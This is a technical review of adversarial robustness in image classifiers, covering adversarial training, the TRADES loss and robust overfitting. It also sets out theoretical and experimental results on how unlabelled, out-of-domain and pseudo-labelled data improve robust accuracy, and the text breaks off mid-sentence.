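# Unlabelled data, out-of-domain data and pre-training as means to adversarial robustness

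## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the shortage of data

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input on purpose to cause a mistake. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly will usually mislabel a copy in which each pixel has been deliberately changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*.

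The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of the originals. It is only partly effective, and the main suspected cause is a lack of data. A training set large enough for ordinary classification seems too small for robust classification. Labelled images are expensive because people have to label them, so since 2019 researchers have looked for extra training images that need no new labels for the task. How much these images help depends on where they come from and how they are used in training.

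### Measuring robustness

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore set a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the usual rule, the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε, regardless of changes to the others. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget for small images is 8/255, or eight steps in either direction. The main alternative, the ℓ2 norm, limits the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

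*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack within the budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, reached 96.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

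Robust accuracy is measured against a named attack because nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Ideally, an image would count as safe only if no such change fooled the classifier. But a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings. An attack searches this space, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the image is safe. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, and it falls as attacks improve. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with increasing effort. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

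Since 2020, researchers have commonly measured robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Many earlier defences had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than researchers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack to standardise its rankings.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which someone can prove that the classifier stays correct under every perturbation within a given radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since the classifier may also be robust on images without a proof.

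Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds photographed digits, about 73,000 for training plus 531,000 extra labelled images.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which experimenters sometimes shrink to CIFAR-10's size.

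### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make a loss L small on average over the training images. The loss is high where the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For the current weights and one image x, the inner maximum is over all changes δ within the budget and is reached by the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is over the weights, so the goal of training is to find weights under which even the worst change does little harm. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network.

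Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights still. For each value, the gradient's sign gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
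3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign counts, so all values move equally far.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

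where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of images within the budget of x. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary weight update on the altered images follows. By the next time the same image comes round the weights have changed, so the search starts afresh. All this makes adversarial training at least ten times as slow as ordinary training, by Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate.

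The fast gradient sign method, a version that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. When ε was large, it failed as a training method because the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that one step produces and had no robustness to PGD. To test whether PGD gets near the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes could still exist where gradient methods do not find them.

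Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

### The TRADES loss

A network under attack can fail on an image in two ways. It may get the clean image wrong, or it may get it right and then change its answer when the pixels shift. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote robust error as the sum of these two failures and built a loss with a separate term for each, which they named TRADES. In the notation of Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, it is

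$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

where $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes.

The classification term, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the ordinary loss on the clean image and keeps clean accuracy high. The stability term compares the prediction on the clean image with the prediction on the permitted image x′ that changes it most, which PGD again finds approximately. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two predictions agree and positive when they differ. Lowering it pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images.

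The weight β sets the price of stability in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The tradeoff worsens as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds eighteen points of robust accuracy and loses about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and loses two. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack.

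The label y appears only in the classification term, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, any photograph can be used in the stability term, labelled or not. Some labels are still needed, because a network that returned the same probabilities for every image would have a stability penalty of exactly zero but be useless.

### The robust generalisation gap

By 2018 adversarial training had stalled on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, was about 100% on training images but only 47% on test images. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues report a similar gap in robust accuracy, with 100% on training images and 45.8% on test images.

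The *robust generalisation gap*, here roughly 54 points, is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images under the same attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses this definition.

The network became robust around the 50,000 training images, but this robustness did not carry over to new ones. If the network had been too small, or if training had failed to reduce the loss, robust accuracy would have been poor on the training images too. Adversarial training generalises better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in near black and white, where Schmidt and colleagues found robust accuracy of around 90% and a fairly small gap between training and test images.

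They suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small. To test this, they trained networks on subsets of increasing size from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and recorded the best accuracy at each size. The networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show such a plateau, so the experiment supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it. They also proved that, on one simple artificial distribution, every learning algorithm needs more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

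Some of the gap comes from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust error on CIFAR-10's test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust loss on training images kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*. Saving the network when its test error was lowest gave plain adversarial training about the same robust error as TRADES, whose published 43.4% also came from an early checkpoint. Researchers who credit extra data with a gain of a few points therefore need to rule out a better stopping time first.

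Early stopping still leaves more than 40% of test images misclassified under attack. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none on its own improved much on early stopping. The exception was semi-supervised training, which adds unlabelled images and produced better networks at some points in training, though its results varied widely. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still reports robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, which is mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets.

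Two theoretical papers from 2026 limit how general the claim about data can be. They concern *sample complexity*, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, asked for guarantees that hold whatever distribution the data come from. Measured that way, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. (Montasser proved this for the case where some classifier in the chosen family is perfectly robust, Hanneke and Shaeiri without that assumption.)

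This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because a guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one, where ordinary learning already needs a great many examples. On an easier distribution, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, and Hanneke and Shaeiri note that large gaps appear in practice. Their learner also differs from the usual form of adversarial training. It trains many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes, whereas a single robust classifier trained on all the data can fail even in simple cases. The shortage of data may therefore be due partly to the training method and the kind of image, rather than to robustness itself.

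Results on test images have improved a good deal since 2018. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD attack used in 2018. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The realistic ceiling for robust accuracy is also below 100%. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people score around 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label.

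### Where more data could come from

The direct solution would be to pay people to label many more photographs, but that is expensive. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) asked whether labels were what was lacking. With the CIFAR-10 figures of 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy, about 13% of test images are misclassified before any attack, and another 41% are classified correctly until the attack changes the answer. Most of the errors therefore come from unstable predictions, and one can measure how stable predictions are around an image without having its label.

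Other papers cite that DeepMind paper under several names, including "Uesato et al. (2019)" and "Stanforth et al. (2019)". Jonathan Uesato, Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and Po-Sen Huang contributed equally and are listed first, in random order, followed by Robert Stanforth, Alhussein Fawzi and Pushmeet Kohli. Carmon and colleagues cite the paper as Uesato et al., Rice and colleagues cite it as Alayrac et al., and Zhang and colleagues use a citation key that begins with Stanforth.

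Researchers have drawn the extra images from four kinds of source:

- Unlabelled images from the task's own distribution. These show the same classes in the same style as the labelled set. Experimenters often simulate the situation by hiding labels they already have, as Carmon and colleagues did with SVHN's 531,000 extra images. They can then put the true labels back and see how much the labels were worth.
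- Unlabelled images from elsewhere, such as the web. Supply is almost unlimited, but many of the images show none of the task's classes. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 out of 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and largely uncurated collection.
- Labelled images from another task. The network first trains on a large dataset with that dataset's own labels (*pre-training*) and then continues on the target task (*fine-tuning*). Hendrycks and colleagues went from a shrunken ImageNet to CIFAR-10 in this way. The labels are not free, but somebody has already paid for them.
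- Generated images. A generative model, trained on real images, produces new ones in any number, and their value depends on how faithful and how varied they are.

The boundaries between these are not always clear. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so extra images may come from the same collection as the original training set. ImageNet also overlaps with CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove 153 related classes for one of their checks. When robust accuracy rises after such data is added, possible reasons include the images' resemblance to the target task and the amount of data added.

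## Why robust learning needs more inputs but not more labels

Robust learning can take far more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple mathematical model, and a year later Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues independently proved that nearly all of the additional data in that model can be unlabelled. The model has two classes and no neural network, so its error rates can be calculated from a formula.

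### The two-Gaussian model

An input x is a list of d numbers, which stand in for pixel values. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is the class mean plus noise:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The positive class has mean μ and the negative class −μ. The learner doesn't know μ. Carmon and colleagues fix the scale as follows:

$$\|\mu\|^2 = d, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \tfrac12$$

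A typical coordinate of μ therefore has size about 1, while the noise in it is usually much larger. One coordinate gives little information about the label, but thousands combined give much more. The number $n_0$ sets the difficulty and is roughly the number of labelled examples needed to train a passable ordinary classifier. Schmidt and colleagues' original version corresponds to $n_0 = 1$, up to constants.

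The learner uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and returns the sign of the total, $\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x)$. To get the weights it flips the sign of the negative examples and averages everything:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

This average equals μ plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. No attack takes part in the training.

Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For any weights θ, the two error rates are

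$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{standard}} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right), \qquad \mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta - \varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The standard error is one minus clean accuracy, and the robust error is one minus robust accuracy under the strongest possible attack. That attack moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times $\|\theta\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

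Positive and negative noise in the weights mostly cancels across coordinates in $\mu^\top\theta$, but not in $\|\theta\|_1$, which sums the weights' absolute values. A noisy estimate of μ therefore gives the attacker many large weights to exploit, most of which have little to do with the class.

Suppose d = 10,000, $n_0$ = 1, σ = 10, μ is all ones and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.25. After one labelled example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 10. The signal $\mu^\top\theta$ is about 10,000 and the length ‖θ‖ is about 1,005, so the standard classification error is Q(0.995), or 16%. The absolute values of the weights sum to about 80,200, so the attacker can reduce the signal by 0.25 × 80,200, or about 20,000. That is twice the signal, and the robust error is 84%.

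A learner who knew μ and used it as the weights would lose only 2,500 of the 10,000 to the attacker. The robust error would be Q(7.5), which is practically zero. So an excellent robust linear classifier exists, but one example is not enough to find it.

### How many examples robustness takes

Carmon and colleagues give two guarantees for the averaging classifier, which hold once $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ exceeds some constant:

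- With $n \ge n_0$ labelled examples, the expected standard error is at most 1/3.
- With $n \ge 4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ labelled examples, the expected robust error is at most 0.1%.

The second requirement exceeds the first by a factor of $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, which grows with the square root of the dimension.

A cleverer learner could not avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound for every learning method, linear or not, with unlimited computing power. In Carmon and colleagues' scaling it reads

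$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}}{8\log d} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}] \ge \frac12\Big(1 - \frac1d\Big)$$

where the coordinates of μ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution. An error of one half is what a classifier gets by giving the same answer every time.

The proof starts from the best estimate of μ that n examples allow. Its coordinates have typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of the d coordinates is only about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. If the largest is below ε, the attacker can subtract the entire estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Given only the training data, the two classes then look identical, so this one attack makes every classifier, however it was trained, misclassify half the inputs on average.

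This bound applies to the total number of inputs, labelled and unlabelled. A learner can always ignore labels, so a mixture of labelled and unlabelled points can't do better than the same number of labelled ones. Robustness in this model therefore needs more inputs, whether or not they are labelled.

The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of order log d, and the constants are loose. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the lower bound rules out only n below 0.09, which is no restriction. At this ε and $n_0$, it starts to rule out n = 1 at around four million dimensions. The proofs of the two guarantees also don't cover the example's parameter values, so its numbers come from the exact error formulas.

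The gap also depends on how strong the attack is. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for budgets up to $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, provided the noise is small enough. In the example, that limit is 0.025. At that budget, the one-label classifier would have a robust error of about 21%, not far above its standard error of 16%.

### Self-training in the model

A classifier with 16% standard error is useless under attack, but it labels most ordinary inputs correctly. Carmon and colleagues use it for that:

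1. Average the n labelled examples to get the intermediate weights $\hat\theta_{\text{int}}$.
2. Give each unlabelled input $\tilde x_i$ the pseudo-label $\tilde y_i = \mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta_{\text{int}}^\top \tilde x_i)$.
3. Average again, over the ñ pseudo-labelled points only: $\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i$.

(For neural networks, adversarial training replaces the second average, as the next section describes.)

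Their theorem states that with $n_0$ labels and

$$\tilde n \ge 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

unlabelled points, the expected robust error is at most 0.1%. The fully labelled version of the guarantee has 4 in place of 288. So self-training takes a constant factor more inputs, whatever the dimension, and it needs labels for only as many as an ordinary classifier would.

To see why the wrong pseudo-labels do so little damage, split the final weights into signal and noise:

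$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i$$

Each correct pseudo-label contributes +μ to the average and each wrong one −μ, so γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If a third are wrong, γ is 1/3. As ñ grows, the noise averages out while γ stays about the same. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of θ, so shrinking the signal by a constant factor does no harm once the noise is small enough.

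The proof has to account for the fact that each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own input, so $\tilde y_i z_i$ is not exactly Gaussian. This dependence is only along the direction of $\hat\theta_{\text{int}}$. The proof can therefore treat the noise in the other d − 1 directions as independent of the labels, and it uses a crude bound for the remaining direction.

Dividing the final weights by γ gives a noise variance per coordinate of σ²/(γ²ñ), so with the labelling errors, ñ pseudo-labelled points are worth about γ²ñ truly labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues' proof assumes only that γ is at least 1/6, which accounts for a factor of 36 in the theorem. Their bound on the noise adds a factor of 2, making 72, and 4 × 72 gives 288. If the first classifier were no better than chance, γ would be about zero and more unlabelled data would hardly help.

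In the example, the one-label classifier is right on 84% of inputs, so γ is 0.68 and each pseudo-labelled point is worth about 0.46 of a labelled one. With ten such points, the signal is 6,800 and the attacker can remove about 6,450, leaving about 350. With a hundred points, the attacker can remove only about 2,440.

| Points in the final average | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 true label | 16% | 84% |
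| 10 pseudo-labels | 2% | 46% |
| 10 true labels | 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 pseudo-labels | below 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 100 true labels | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

(These figures put each random quantity at its average and ignore the slight dependence between pseudo-labels and noise.)

True labels are clearly better than pseudo-labels when there are ten points, but the difference hardly matters with a hundred. Labelling fresh points with the improved classifier would also remove nearly all the wrong pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues compare their procedure to two steps of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between guessing labels and re-estimating the class means.

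### When some of the data are irrelevant

To model the irrelevant images in a web collection, Carmon and colleagues draw only a fraction α of the unlabelled points from the two classes. The rest are pure noise centred at zero.

The intermediate classifier still labels the irrelevant points, since it has no way to abstain. They add nothing to the signal, which shrinks from γμ to αγμ, but they add as much noise as the others. By the same reasoning as before, ñ points are then worth α²γ²ñ labelled ones. The guarantee becomes

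$$\tilde n \ge \frac{288\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

The total number of points therefore grows by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant points by a factor of 1/α. If half the data are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many points in total and twice as many relevant ones.

Adding irrelevant points can thus be worse than adding none. In the example, 50 relevant pseudo-labelled points give a robust error of about 1%. Adding 50 irrelevant ones raises it to about 11%.

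Carmon and colleagues also proved that the 1/α² is unavoidable for this procedure. They gave a μ (all ones again) for which fewer points, up to a constant factor, leave the robust error near one half. Their proof does not cover learners that first filter out irrelevant points. There is strong reason to filter in this model, because irrelevant points do harm and can be discarded without loss.

### Other proofs in the same model

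Uesato and colleagues analyse almost the same estimator and reach the same rate. With one labelled example and at least $c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones, where c is a constant, the robust error is at most 1% with high probability. In their detailed proof, c is 256 for budgets ε between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and 1/4, and 100 unlabelled examples are enough for smaller budgets.

The theorem of Uesato and colleagues assumes much less noise, with σ at most $d^{1/4}/32$. The first classifier then gives over 99% of inputs the correct pseudo-label. Carmon and colleagues allow a first classifier that is wrong a third of the time, which is a harder test of self-training. The low noise also means that the problem Uesato and colleagues solve appears only in very high dimensions. At d = 10,000, σ can be at most about 0.31, and a single labelled example would already give a robust classifier at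 ε = 0.25. At that ε, one example stops being enough only when d reaches hundreds of millions.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) replaces pseudo-labels with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out. Here that direction is close to the line through μ and −μ, because the two classes lie at opposite ends of it. Unlabelled points alone are enough to estimate this line, and one labelled example then shows which end is positive.

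Zhai and colleagues prove that this PCA method has a robust error of at most 1% for budgets up to 1/2, using one label and a number of unlabelled points proportional to d. Self-training's requirement grows only with √d, but the theorem shows only that PCA's larger number is enough, and PCA may need fewer. PCA has the advantage of not depending on the quality of a first classifier, since it uses the label only to choose between two opposite directions.

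### Results without the Gaussian assumption

Zhai and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any distribution of inputs. It splits robust error into the same two kinds of failure as the TRADES loss. For any classifier f, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}_x\big[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): f(x') \ne f(x)\big] \;+\; \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{standard}}(f) \;+\; C_n$$

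where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{standard}}$ is the clean error on n labelled examples. The term $C_n$ is the usual allowance for having only n of them, and it is the same as in ordinary learning. The first term, like the stability term in TRADES, contains no label, so labels are needed only for the part that ordinary learning also has to solve. The theorem doesn't settle how many unlabelled inputs it takes to control the first term, which Zhai and colleagues leave to future work.

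One test of this idea on CIFAR-10 kept 10,000 labels and hid the other 40,000. On the unlabelled images, the network was trained to keep its current prediction under a seven-step PGD attack.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled | 73.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| 10,000 labelled, 40,000 unlabelled | 73.4% | 42.5% | 57.9% |
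| 50,000 labelled | 85.4% | 50.0% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images recovered only 5 of the 12.5 points of robust accuracy lost by having fewer labels. However, as the last column shows, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was nearly the same as with all 50,000 labels. The remaining gap was almost entirely due to lower clean accuracy, which these unlabelled images did not improve. This fits the bound well, although a seven-step attack is weak and the experiment covers one network design. With 5,000 labels the gain was smaller, from 30.5% to 33.5% robust accuracy.

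Robust accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When the attack took one step instead of seven, robust accuracy fell to 2.3% with 10,000 labels and 0.1% with 5,000.

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, consider an attacker who can shift the whole data distribution, within a limit on how far the data move on average. For each unlabelled input, the learner computes the worst-case loss under every possible label and combines these losses using weights set by a parameter λ, rather than committing to one pseudo-label. A very negative λ puts most of the weight on the label with the lowest loss, zero weights all labels equally, and a very positive λ puts most of the weight on the label with the highest loss.

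Their guarantee bounds the error under attack, with a margin that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. It applies only if the labelled share of the data exceeds a threshold, the *minimum supervision ratio*. The threshold is low when the inputs carry a lot of information about their labels and the family of models can capture the connection. If the inputs carry no such information, the learner has to choose a pessimistic λ, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes it weak. Since the threshold depends on the unknown true distribution, the theorem is more useful for understanding when unlabelled data can help than for calculating how much to collect.

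In experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the method had lower error under attack than both ordinary pseudo-labelling and the same defence without unlabelled data. It also had lower error on SVHN than virtual adversarial training, an older method that penalises unstable predictions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which of these two methods did better depended on the attack.

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) study how many labels robust learning needs when the distribution could be anything, in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*. In ordinary learning, that number depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. They use $\mathrm{VC}_U$, which adds the requirement that a classifier give a single answer throughout each point's perturbation set. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is never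 larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

The value of unlabelled data is easiest to see when the learner knows which inputs can occur. Without using any labels, the learner can then discard every classifier whose prediction changes within the perturbation budget of a possible input. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, the learner keeps it. Choosing among the remaining classifiers takes fewer labels because there are fewer of them.

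When the learner has only a sample of inputs, Attias and colleagues use an algorithm called GRASS, which resembles self-training:

1. Count a classifier as wrong on any input where its answer changes within the budget.
2. Learn a first classifier from the labelled examples under this rule.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with it.
4. Run a robust learning algorithm on those pseudo-labels.

The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{VC}_U$ divided by the allowed error. The number of unlabelled inputs needed is about the number of labelled examples a fully supervised robust learner would need. For any k, there are families of classifiers for which supervised robust learning needs at least k labels, while GRASS needs about k unlabelled inputs and a number of labels that does not grow with k. Ordinary, non-robust learning has no comparable gap when the data distribution is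 arbitrary.

More recent work mostly reduces the number of unlabelled inputs needed. GRASS needs as many as the robust learner in its last step, so using the learner that Hanneke and Shaeiri published in 2026 there should reduce the number to about what ordinary learning requires. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) substitutes a simpler learner in that step. However, its guarantee is weaker, because it compares the result with the best classifier under a slightly larger perturbation budget, and the number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows with the dimension of the data.

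All this relies on the family containing a perfectly robust classifier. If its best member instead has robust error η, GRASS with few labels guarantees only that the robust error is at most about 3η, which would be 75% if η were 25%. Attias and colleagues proved that no method limited to a number of labels proportional to $\mathrm{VC}_U$ can always get below about 1.5η. Getting close to η can take as many labels as their lower bound for supervised robust learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs completely. No known image classifier is perfectly robust, so in practice the case for saving labels rests more on experiments than on this theorem.

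### What the Gaussian model leaves out

Wrong pseudo-labels can only weaken the signal when there are two opposite classes, but with ten classes they can also change its direction. For example, a classifier that regularly mistakes cats for dogs would include cats in its average for the dog class, and more data would not correct this. Experiments are needed to determine how well self-training tolerates such systematic errors.

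The model also assumes that the labelled data are sufficient to train a decent ordinary classifier. One label is enough in the model, but photographs require more. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that robust self-training often loses a lot of performance when fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10's training images (5,000) have labels.

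Whether robust learning needs more data also depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with a budget below 1, and one example is then enough. Robust learning in this model therefore doesn't need extra unlabelled inputs.

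MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, behaves similarly. When Schmidt and colleagues built such a rounding step into a network, the network needed significantly fewer MNIST images to become robust, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model is therefore the better guide to colour photographs, though its features are still linear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the analysis to non-linear features and to unlabelled data from a shifted domain.

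The Gaussian model also leaves out optimisation. Its learner computes the weights by averaging, the best attack has a formula, and a good enough estimate of μ is both accurate and robust. More data alone does not make deep networks robust. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, it reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

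## How a model labels its own extra training images

In the Gaussian model, the learner averages the pseudo-labelled points to get a robust classifier. A neural network needs adversarial training instead, and the 2019 papers differ in how they run it on images without true labels. Carmon and colleagues labelled every extra image once, in advance. Uesato and colleagues tried both this and using no fixed labels.

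### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their procedure *robust self-training*:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the n labelled images, with no attack.
2. Run it once over the ñ extra images and record its top class for each one as the pseudo-label $\tilde y$.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss, here TRADES, minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(\theta,\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)$$

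The two training stages use different losses because the first network only has to label unaltered images. It does not need to be robust, and adversarial training would make it less accurate on those images. The labeller for CIFAR-10 classified 96.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the published TRADES network, so a robust labeller of that kind would make nearly four times as many mistakes.

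The weight w controls how much the extra images count. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues gave labelled images more weight because their labels are usually more accurate and the images may also be closer to the task. There were ten times as many pseudo-labelled images (500,000, collected from the web) as labelled ones, but each training batch held 128 of each, which is equivalent to w = 0.1. Over the whole run, the network trained on each labelled image about 100 times and each extra image about 10 times. They set w = 1 on SVHN, where the extra images come from the dataset itself.

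This procedure remains standard. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes semi-supervised adversarial training as labelling the extra images with an ordinary pseudo-labeller, then running weighted adversarial training on the labelled and pseudo-labelled sets.

### Online and fixed targets

Uesato and colleagues start from the question of which part of the error needs labels. Let ℓ be 1 when two classes differ and 0 when they agree, and let $f_\theta(x)$ be the class that the network predicts. The natural risk $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong, and the adversarial risk $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share that it gets wrong under the best possible attack. Then

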